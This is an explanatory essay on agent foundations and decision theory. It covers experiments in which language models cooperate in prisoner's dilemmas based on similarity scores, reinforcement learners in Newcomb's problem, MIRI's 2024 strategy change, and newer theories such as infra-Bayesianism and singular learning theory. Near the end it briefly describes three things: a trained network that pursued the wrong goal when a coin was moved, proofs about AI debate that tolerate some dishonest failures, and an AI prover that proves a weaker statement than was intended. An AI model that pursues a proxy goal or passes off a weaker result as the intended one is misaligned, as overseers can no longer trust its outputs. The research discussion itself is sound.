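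When the researchers didn't mention similarity, every model except the oldest, GPT-4o, defected almost every time. When the models were given similarity scores, six of the nine defected at 0%, reached full cooperation somewhere between 60% and 80%, and cooperated at 100%. GPT-5.4 mini defected at every score. Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated most often at a score of 80%, in 70% of trials, and less often as the score rose further. GPT-4o both cooperated and defected throughout.

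When an evidential reasoner should cooperate depends on how it interprets the score. Suppose the other player copies the agent's choice with probability s. With our earlier payoffs, the table shows what happens under three assumptions about her behaviour the rest of the time.

| When she doesn't copy, she | Value of cooperating | Value of defecting | Cooperate if s is above |
|---|---|---|---|
| defects | 2s | 1 | 1/2 |
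| cooperates | 2 | 3 − 2s | 1/2 |
| does the opposite | 2s | 3 − 2s | 3/4 |

Most models that did such a calculation in their written reasoning assumed she would otherwise defect, and a few assumed she would do the opposite. The observed switching points roughly match this arithmetic.

Kundu and colleagues used the idea to define a new kind of equilibrium. All players use the same strategy, and none would gain by switching to another if each of the others made the same switch with probability b. If b is 0, this is a Nash equilibrium in which everyone uses the same strategy. If b is 1, it is the best strategy they could all adopt together. In their prisoner's dilemma, cooperation is the only such equilibrium when b is above one half. The proofs are short algebra. No fixed-point theorem could prove that an equilibrium always exists, because some games have none for values of b between 0 and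 1.

They devised this theory after seeing how the models reasoned, so its fit with the main experiment isn't a successful prediction. When they changed the payoffs, the models' behaviour mostly shifted in the direction the theory implies. The theory did worse in a public goods game with more players. It again implies that any b above one half is enough for full cooperation, but the models had much more trouble cooperating.

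### What the models write and what they do

The models' written reasoning looks like evidential decision theory. Another model searched it for 17 kinds of justification. At high scores, it found the argument that similar reasoners will choose alike in the reasoning for up to 96% of cases. Concern for the players' total payoff was mostly absent, so the models apparently cooperated because they expected to gain from it.

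But an evidential reasoner should care where the score came from. Kundu and colleagues told five of the models that it measured agreement on one of ten tests, which included expert exam questions, moral dilemmas and two sets of random results, from dice and coins. Two players who happen to toss the same sequence of heads and tails learn nothing about each other's choices. Yet Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5 responded to the random scores much as they did to the others. Only DeepSeek V4 Pro and Gemma 4 31B identified them as noise, and they still cooperated about 25% and 67% of the time, respectively, when the random score was 100%. Three models in the first experiment had also cooperated when told that a score existed but was unavailable.

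So we can't conclude from their written arguments that the models choose by weighing evidence about the other player. We can easily detect this failure without any theory of reflective agents, because we only need to know that a coin toss is not evidence about a decision.

Real similarity scores raised a similar problem. Five models answered 150 questions from each of four tests, and the researchers measured how often their answers agreed. The models then played one another with these scores, in a game where each player gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. The average payoff was 1.73 when the score came from moral questions, but 1.02 when it came from the expert exam, where the answers differed a good deal. When the models instead judged their similarity by reading each other's exam answers and explanations, they thought they were much more alike, and the average payoff rose to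 1.62. However, GPT-5.4 mini had defected at every level of similarity in the first experiment, so a model that cooperates with it because of a high score is likely to get nothing.

In 2023 Caspar Oesterheld and co-authors studied learned policies that choose a move based on a single number that measures how much the two players' policies differ. A policy that cooperates when this number is small is a looser version of CliqueBot, which cooperates only with an exact copy of itself. Kundu and colleagues point out that this work assumed someone could supply a reliable number.

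In a rougher approach, Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner told DeepSeek-V3 to write programs that cooperate with similar code, then paired programs it had written separately. Over ten matches of 20 rounds, the programs cooperated in 85.5% of moves. After a round of mutual cooperation, they cooperated again in 305 of 306 cases. But the instructions also suggested starting with cooperation and falling back on tit-for-tat, which would produce the 305 of 306 even if the programs never compared code.

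In a different line of research, Oesterheld and co-authors asked language models for their views on Newcomb-like problems and found that more capable models tended to favour evidential decision theory. Kundu and colleagues report that Anthropic found the same trend when it evaluated Claude Opus 4.7 in 2026. Writing and scoring such questions requires knowing what each theory recommends, which takes only multiplication for the standard problems. No theorem implied that the trend would go this way.

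This trend is in the attitudes that models state, and they may act differently. Glass cites a 2026 experiment in which stronger reasoners defected more readily in a single round. That is compatible with the trend, because evidential decision theory also recommends defecting when an agent has no reason to think the players' choices are linked. To find out whether a model's stated view guides its choices, researchers would have to vary the real link between the players and see whether the model responds. Kundu and colleagues describe another 2026 experiment, in which Za, Panos and Cuheln told agents whether the other player would reach the same conclusion. Cooperation depended more on this than on whether the two agents ran on the same model, as it should for evidential reasoners.

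### Reinforcement learners in Newcomb's problem

A simple reinforcement learner has no views about decision theory, so we can only study its behaviour. The learners in *Reinforcement Learning in Conflicting Environments for Autonomous Vehicles* (2016) learned the action with the highest expected utility in versions of Newcomb's problem and the prisoner's dilemma. We would expect this if the prediction reliably matches each individual choice, because a learner that keeps an average payoff for each action will find that taking one box pays far more, and will do so without considering causation.

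The result changes if the predictor responds to the learner's policy but can't foresee its random choices. Suppose the learner takes one box with probability p, and the predictor fills the opaque box with probability p. Taking one box then earns p × $1,000,000 on average, and taking both earns $1,000 more. The learner therefore shifts towards taking both, which lowers p until the opaque box is almost always empty.

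Learners of this kind estimate the value of each action and come to prefer the highest. Bell, Linsefors and colleagues (2021) proved in *Reinforcement Learning in Newcomblike Environments* that any policy such a learner settles on must be ratifiable (still best for an agent that knows it has that policy). In the example above, taking both boxes is ratifiable and taking one is not, so the learner can't settle on the more profitable policy of taking one.

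Bell and colleagues also proved that a ratifiable policy always exists in their setting, but that in some cases a learner normally can't converge to it. The earlier game with two closed boxes shows how this might happen, since favouring either box makes the other one better and only an even split is ratifiable. A learner that takes the box with the higher estimate, apart from occasional experiments, will favour one box until its estimate falls below the other's, then switch, and keep switching forever.

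Here a formal result predicts what a class of learned systems will do, using ratifiability, a concept philosophers developed for ideal agents. A ratifiable policy is a kind of equilibrium, so a fixed-point theorem is the natural way to prove that one always exists. The $1,000 difference alone is enough to predict that the learner will end up taking both boxes. The prediction doesn't automatically extend to language models, because developers mostly train them by other methods.

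Alexander, Castaneda and colleagues (2021) built on this work in *Extending Environments to Measure Self-reflection in Reinforcement Learning*. They proposed testing learners in many environments that simulate the learner and respond to what it would do. They argued that a learner could do well on average only by taking its own behaviour into account.

In *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness*, Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues (2026) built an agent that uses infra-Bayesianism, a theory for agents whose hypotheses may not include the true world. When the agent has no basis for assigning probabilities to several hypotheses, it judges each policy by the hypothesis under which that policy does worst. Suppose one machine pays $5 and another pays either $9 or $2, with unknown probabilities. A Bayesian who gives the two amounts equal weight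 values the second machine at $5.50 and chooses it. The infra-Bayesian agent values the second machine at $2 and chooses the first.

Aryal and colleagues report that their agent did better than classical learners in the worst case when such probabilities were missing, and that it chose the optimal strategy in Newcomb's problem. They describe the agent as a proof of concept for problems with finitely many outcomes and no changing state. Because they gave it a model of the type of environment it faces, its success is stronger evidence that the theory can run on a computer than of how a trained network would choose.

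Newcomb's problem doesn't really need the new theory either. If the predictor knows the agent's policy, an agent could commit to taking one box for 100 games and two boxes for another 100, then compare the totals. With a perfect predictor, it would earn $100 million from taking one box and $100,000 from taking two. Standard value-based learners don't make this comparison because they compare single actions under their current policy.

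## How did research on the foundations of agency change in the 2020s?

MIRI, where much of the disputed mathematics came from, parted with its agent foundations team in 2024, at about the time other researchers were starting to test decision theories on language models. The reason MIRI gave was not that advanced mathematics had proved useless, and the theorists who carried on didn't all turn to simpler models and experiments.

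### Why MIRI stopped

In its *2024 Mission and Strategy Update*, MIRI (2024) dates its focus on agent foundations to 2013 and says that it prioritized more engineering-heavy projects from 2017 to 2020. In MIRI's *2020 Updates and Strategy* (2020), Nate Soares wrote that the 2017 project he had been most excited about had "largely failed". This mostly unpublished project was separate from the work on logical induction and decision theory, and sought practical foundations for an AI system that wouldn't depend on gradient descent. Soares didn't know whether it had failed because of the team's mistakes, the difficulty of the subject or a flaw in the theory. He thought it was moving too slowly, given how soon powerful AI might arrive.

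In the same update, MIRI named Garrabrant's Cartesian frames and the infra-Bayesianism of Vanessa Kosoy and Alex Appel as its most interesting public work of the year. The agent foundations team stayed the same size through 2021 and 2022, and MIRI did not try to expand it.

MIRI's January 2024 strategy put policy and communications above research. MIRI now wanted governments to agree to halt progress towards smarter-than-human AI, and it doubted that technical work would succeed unless such an agreement allowed more time. In a poll in autumn 2023, its researchers' median forecast was that artificial general intelligence was nine years away. Soares and Yudkowsky had come to think that people should find ways to enhance human intelligence before attempting alignment at all. Lisa Thiergart, also at MIRI, dissented in a footnote. She thought research was MIRI's greater strength in the longer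 run, and suggested using its experience with agent foundations to build theoretical frameworks for safety standards.

The team, including Garrabrant, left MIRI at the end of June 2024. MIRI explained in its newsletter that Soares and Yudkowsky, who had set the team up, had become increasingly pessimistic about getting significant results in time. MIRI's leaders considered giving the team a new focus, or keeping it as an independent group with its own restricted funds, but decided against both. Lack of money doesn't seem to have forced the decision, since MIRI (2024) projected reserves of $16 million at the end of that year, enough for just over two years.

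MIRI gave lack of time as its reason. It didn't report that simpler models had given the same results, or that the theorems had turned out to be irrelevant. A commenter on the January strategy objected that perhaps 10 to 20 people had ever tried an original approach to alignment, many of them with similar assumptions, so slow progress is weak evidence about how hard the problem is. That is fair, but such a small sample also gives us little reason to expect success. In the discussion of a fundraising appeal by MIRI (2025), an employee gave the personal view that the team had been "a slam dunk at the time", because many of its ideas had become basic to discussions of agency.

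Demski wrote in *Leaving MIRI, Seeking Funding* that he had been out of a job for a little over a month and had no funding yet. He had opened a Patreon page and expected to keep working on agent foundations, mainly on how agents can trust their successors. He and his colleagues wrote a funding proposal for this work that also covers when people can justifiably trust AI systems and whether AI systems will choose to interfere with human decisions.

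The field is small but still active. Udell, Gietelink Oldenziel and colleagues (2025) announced a five-day conference on the mathematics of agency, the third of its kind, to be held for about 35 people at Carnegie Mellon University in March 2026. *Theory*, part of an online review of AI safety research, lists ten papers under agent foundations, four under tiling agents, ten under natural abstractions and six under Kosoy's programme.

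### Simpler tools for earlier questions

Demski and Garrabrant's Emmy has no function from acts to outcomes, because nothing marks where she ends and the rest of the world begins. Garrabrant's Cartesian frames allow for many ways of drawing that boundary. A frame is a table in which each row is something the agent could do, each column is something its surroundings could do, and each cell is the resulting world. Here is a frame for a watchman with a lamp.

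| | A visitor comes | Nobody comes |
|---|---|---|
| Lamp always on | Lit, visitor | Lit, nobody |
| Lamp always off | Dark, visitor | Dark, nobody |
| On only for visitors | Lit, visitor | Dark, nobody |
| Off only for visitors | Dark, visitor | Lit, nobody |

The watchman controls the lamp because it is lit in every cell of one row and dark in every cell of another. He observes whether a visitor comes because, for any two rows, there is a third that matches the first when somebody comes and the second when nobody does. But he can't observe, in this sense, whether the lamp is lit. He would need a row that matches "always off" whenever the lamp is lit and "always on" whenever it is dark. Such a row is impossible because the lamp would have to be dark in any cell where it is lit, and lit in any cell where it is dark. The same argument shows that no agent can both observe and control the same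 fact.

This is the contradiction we met with the program that does the opposite of what an oracle predicts, but here a small table is enough to derive it. It also helps to describe the agent that always takes the five-dollar bill. Once that agent has proved which bill it will take, it has in effect observed its own act, so we shouldn't expect a table in which it knows the act to be one in which it controls the act. The table doesn't tell us what the ten would have been worth, or which table a real agent should use. (Garrabrant also uses category theory to define when one frame describes a part of the agent in another, so the whole framework is harder than this example.)

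In his 2021 work on finite factored sets, Garrabrant asked how we can infer which of two facts comes first without deciding in advance which variables the world contains. Suppose a coin lands heads 30% of the time, and a clerk records each toss but makes a mistake 10% of the time. Let X be the toss, Y the record, and Z whether the clerk made a mistake. X and Z are independent, because the clerk is as likely to make a mistake on heads as on tails. Y and Z are dependent, because the clerk records heads 34% of the time overall but 70% of the time when making a mistake.

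Garrabrant treats the world as built from independent factors. The history of a fact is the smallest set of factors that settles it, and one fact comes before another if its history is part of the other's. We can now show that the toss comes before the record:

1. X and Z are independent, so (unless this is a coincidence) their histories have no factor in common.
2. Anyone who knows Y and Z can work out X, so every factor in X's history is in the history of Y or of Z.
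3. None of them is in Z's history, so they are all in Y's.
4. By the same argument, Z's history is also part of Y's. Since it shares nothing with X's, Y's history is larger than X's.

With a fair coin, Y and Z would be independent too, and we couldn't tell from the statistics which came first. The example needs only multiplication and some reasoning about sets. The theory's main theorem, which links shared histories to statistical dependence in general, takes more work but still concerns finite sets. Garrabrant hoped to apply the theory to embedded agents, because it's unclear what comes first when a predictor works out a choice in advance.

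John Wentworth and David Lorell asked whether two minds that predict the world equally well must share concepts, a question that bears more directly on trained networks. If two reporters write separately about a football match and their articles have only the final score in common, we can find the score in either article alone. Once we know the score, we learn nothing more about one article by reading the other. Wentworth and Lorell call a hidden quantity with both properties a natural latent.

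A second mind might make the same predictions about the articles but explain them by some quantity Q of its own, which is also a natural latent. Q can be worked out from either article, so both articles always give the same value for it. But once we know the score, the articles are independent, so they can be certain to give the same value only if the score determines Q. By the same reasoning, Q determines the score, so each mind can translate the other's concept into its own.

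Levine notes that the conditions need only hold approximately, which matters because real data will rarely meet them exactly. The translation is guaranteed only for concepts that are natural latents. If one reporter forgets to give the score, the score is no longer a natural latent, and a network might well rely on quantities of that kind. Levine also mentions Sam Eisenstat's condensation, a different approach to explaining where an agent's concepts come from.

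These three theories address the earlier questions of what counts as an agent, a moment in time or a concept. None of them offers an easier substitute for a fixed-point theorem or shows that players with rich beliefs about one another can be consistent, so they don't affect the case for reflective oracles.

### Harder mathematics for agents that are wrong about the world

The worst-case rule in Kosoy and Appel's infra-Bayesianism, which appeared earlier in the choice between two machines, makes learning awkward. For example, an agent might face an urn with 90 balls, of which 30 are red and the other 60 are black or yellow in unknown proportions. It has to choose between two bets, each with a $90 prize. One pays if the ball drawn is red or yellow, and the other pays if it is black or yellow.

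With 90 balls and a $90 prize, each winning ball adds $1 to a bet's expected value. In the worst case there are no yellow balls, and the first bet is worth $30. The second always has 60 winning balls and is worth $60, so the agent chooses it. Somebody then draws a ball, announces that it isn't yellow, and lets the agent change its mind. If the agent updates each hypothesis separately, the second bet is now worth nothing in the worst case, since there may be no black balls, while the first is still worth at least $30. The agent switches to the first bet, although before the draw it would have paid to prevent itself from switching.

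| Worst-case value | Red or yellow | Black or yellow |
|---|---|---|
| Before the draw | $30 | $60 |
| After "not yellow", updating each hypothesis separately | $30 | $0 |
| After "not yellow", with the infra-Bayesian rule | $30 | $60 |

For each hypothesis, the infra-Bayesian rule also keeps track of how probable the announcement was and how much the agent would have won on yellow. The comparison then comes out the same as before the draw, so the agent has no reason to distrust its later self. Updateless agents similarly follow a policy of paying $10 after losing a coin toss.

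The urn example needs only arithmetic, but the general theory has to cover endless sequences of observations. Its hypotheses are convex sets of probability distributions with extra terms attached, and proving results about them requires functional analysis, the study of infinite-dimensional spaces. In 2020 MIRI found the theory interesting because it seemed to apply to many problems at once, including decision theory, embedded agency and reflection.

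Kosoy's later work is often closer to ordinary learning theory. In *Ambiguous Online Learning* (2025), she studies a learner that may give several answers at once. If the true rule allows rain or snow tomorrow, "rain" is a mistake if it snows, and "rain, snow or sun" is a mistake whatever happens, because the rule excludes sun. The learner may never discover the second kind of mistake. Kosoy proves that, for any set of rules, the best learner makes either a fixed number of mistakes, about √N, or about N over N rounds, ignoring logarithmic factors.

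The programme has continued on a small scale. ALTER (2024), an Israeli research organisation, reported work by trainee researchers on infra-Bayesian haggling and on how long calculations take on string machines, one of Kosoy's simplified models of computation. The older line of research hasn't disappeared, as the 2025 paper on embedded universal prediction relies on a fixed point that no program can compute.

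### What a competent agent's choices reveal

Others stopped working on decision theory without turning to experiments. Alex Altair wrote *My research agenda in agent foundations* after about a year of independent work that began in 2022. He lists his tools as probability, computability and dynamical systems (the study of how states change over time). He leaves out functional decision theory and game theory, partly because MIRI had already covered them comparatively well. One problem on his agenda is how to prove that anything that succeeds in a wide range of worlds must build a model of the one it is in.

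Jonathan Richens and Tom Everitt have proved a theorem of this kind, and Levine illustrates it with a choice between two treatments. Treatment A cures 90% of patients when a hidden variable is 1 and none when it is 0. Treatment B cures 60% when the variable is 0 and none when it is 1. An experimenter sets the variable to 1 with probability α, tells the agent what α is, and watches which treatment it picks. A works with probability 0.9α and B with probability 0.6(1 − α). These are equal at α = 0.4, so an agent that always picks the better treatment switches from B to A as α rises past 0.4. From that value alone, the experimenter can infer that the agent treats A's cure rate as 0.6/0.4 = 1.5 times B's.

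This reveals only the ratio of the cure rates, since rates of 60% and 40% would produce the same switch. But suppose we add a third treatment known to cure half of all patients. The agent will prefer A to this treatment only when α is above 5/9, and dividing 0.5 by 5/9 gives A's cure rate of 0.9.

The method also works for imperfect agents. An agent whose cure rate is up to 3 percentage points below the best possible may switch anywhere between α = 0.38 and α = 0.42, so the experimenter knows that the ratio is between about 1.38 and 1.63.

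Richens and Everitt's proof repeats this step for many different interventions, including some that hide part of what the agent would normally see. If the agent always responds with the best policy, its choices determine the causal graph (which variables affect which) and the probabilities for everything that influences its score. If the agent falls slightly short of the best policy, the error in the recovered model is at most proportional to the shortfall. The theorem covers almost all cases, except coincidences such as exact ties.

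A thermostat fails this test because, as Levine points out, it will make a cold room colder if we wire its output to an air conditioner instead of a heater. To keep succeeding after changes like this, an agent has to respond to how its surroundings work.

The theorem depends on strong assumptions. The agent's decision can't change the variables in its environment, so there are no long chains of consequences. The agent must know which intervention is in force, and the experimenter must know what the agent is trying to achieve. If the experimenter doesn't know the agent's goal, the switch at 0.4 is ambiguous, because the agent might believe that both treatments cure 60% of the relevant patients but care one and a half times as much about the patients A cures.

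A 2025 sequel by Richens, Everitt and David Abel goes beyond single decisions to agents that can pursue many different goals, each made up of a series of sub-goals. The idea is similar. Suppose a door opens on 70% of pushes, and an agent can choose between two goals for the next 100 pushes, opening the door more than k times or opening it at most k times. A competent agent will choose the first goal when k is well below 70 and the second when k is well above it, so we can estimate from its choices how often it expects the door to open. With n sub-goals, the error in this estimate shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, so going from 100 sub-goals to 10,000 cuts it by a factor of ten. Levine reports that the result holds even for agents that usually fail.

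These theorems don't depend on how the agent was built, so they can apply to a trained network. The basic step is to solve an equation. Applying them to a particular network would be harder, because we would have to know that it does well under every intervention or goal the theorem covers, and tests can only sample these. "Contains a world model" means only that somebody could calculate a model from the agent's choices, which would also be true of an enormous table of correct answers. Levine lists a more practical version of the first theorem as an open problem. The existing method assumes unlimited exact answers about the agent's policy, and he asks how many experiments we would need if each one showed only a single choice.

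### A different kind of advanced mathematics

The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body, supports theoretical research through its Alignment Project. *Learning Theory*, one of the project's research agendas, is almost entirely about systems produced by training. Its questions include why training runs with the same design can end in different solutions, and whether researchers can predict when a network is about to develop harmful tendencies. It argues that without a theory we are "essentially building AGI through trial-and-error".

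Some of UK AISI's questions overlap with the older programme. AI systems already call other models and run code while they work, so UK AISI wants a formal account of agents that learn to use such an internal channel. It also wants guarantees for agents that can run on real hardware, rather than for ideal predictors such as Solomonoff induction, and suggests Kosoy's string machines as a possible starting point.

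Some proposals have AI systems debate each other in front of a human judge, with proofs that honesty is the best strategy at equilibrium. UK AISI points out that such a proof applies to a real system only if training gets close enough to the equilibrium. Some of these proofs also allow a small fraction of failures. If that fraction is one in a thousand, a system that answers a million questions may fail a thousand times, which would be unacceptable where a single error could cause a disaster.

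In his September 2026 invitation to mathematicians, Levine makes a broader case for theory. He wants definitions precise enough for engineers to measure whether an AI system is legible, steerable and cooperative. One of his examples is a recommendation system meant to benefit its users. If nobody defines "benefit" and the company measures time spent on the platform instead, content that leaves people angry or addicted will score well. This is a good argument for careful definitions, but like the money-making part of "Embedded Agency", it doesn't need advanced mathematics.

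Other parts of his invitation do involve advanced mathematics. Singular learning theory, developed by the statistician Sumio Watanabe, uses algebraic geometry to study which solutions a learner favours. For example, a model with two parameters, a and b, each between −1 and 1, could have the error a² + b², which is zero only at a single point, or a²b², which is zero everywhere on two crossing lines. If we pick the parameters at random, the first error is below 0.0001 about 0.008% of the time. The second is below 0.0001 about 5.6% of the time, roughly 700 times as often.

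Watanabe showed how to measure this difference with a number called the learning coefficient, which is smaller when good solutions are more plentiful. As a Bayesian learner sees more data, it puts more weight on the solutions with the smallest coefficient. Calculating the coefficient by hand takes advanced algebraic geometry, but researchers can estimate it for large networks by sampling. They have seen the estimates jump at certain moments in training, apparently as new internal structure forms.

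This mathematics is more advanced than the fixed-point theorems, and it's about the systems people actually train. But Watanabe's theorem is about Bayesian learning, and nobody has proved that gradient descent selects solutions in the same way. The theory also doesn't imply that the favoured solution is the one the designers wanted. Levine describes a network trained to collect a coin that was always at the right-hand end of a video game level. The network learned to move right, and it kept moving right when the researchers moved the coin.

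### Do AI provers make the mathematics cheaper?

If the main problem with this research is that it is slow, AI systems that can do mathematics might strengthen the case for it. One supporter of MIRI's former team, who commented on the news of its departure, had wanted to keep this kind of research ready for a time when AI could help with it.

The Lean proofs about program games and the repair of Critch's theorem are some evidence that the time has come. Levine adds that Claude Fable wrote about 200 pages of open problems in one night in July 2026. He then had GPT-5.6 Sol check whether the problems were open, clearly stated and plausibly relevant to safety, and started a public list with those that passed. Mario Brčić maintains a separate collection of computer-checked proofs related to safety, which includes verdicts on attempts to solve Levine's problems.

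These examples suggest that writing and checking proofs has become much easier, but we don't know by how much, because nobody has compared the time or money such a result takes with and without AI. Much of the difficulty in agent foundations has also been in finding the right statement to prove, and somebody still has to sort through the 200 pages of problems that a night's work can produce.

Levine gives an imaginary example of what can still go wrong. An AI tool for proving inequalities returns a correct formal proof, but of a weaker statement than the one the mathematician had in mind. A proof checker would accept it.
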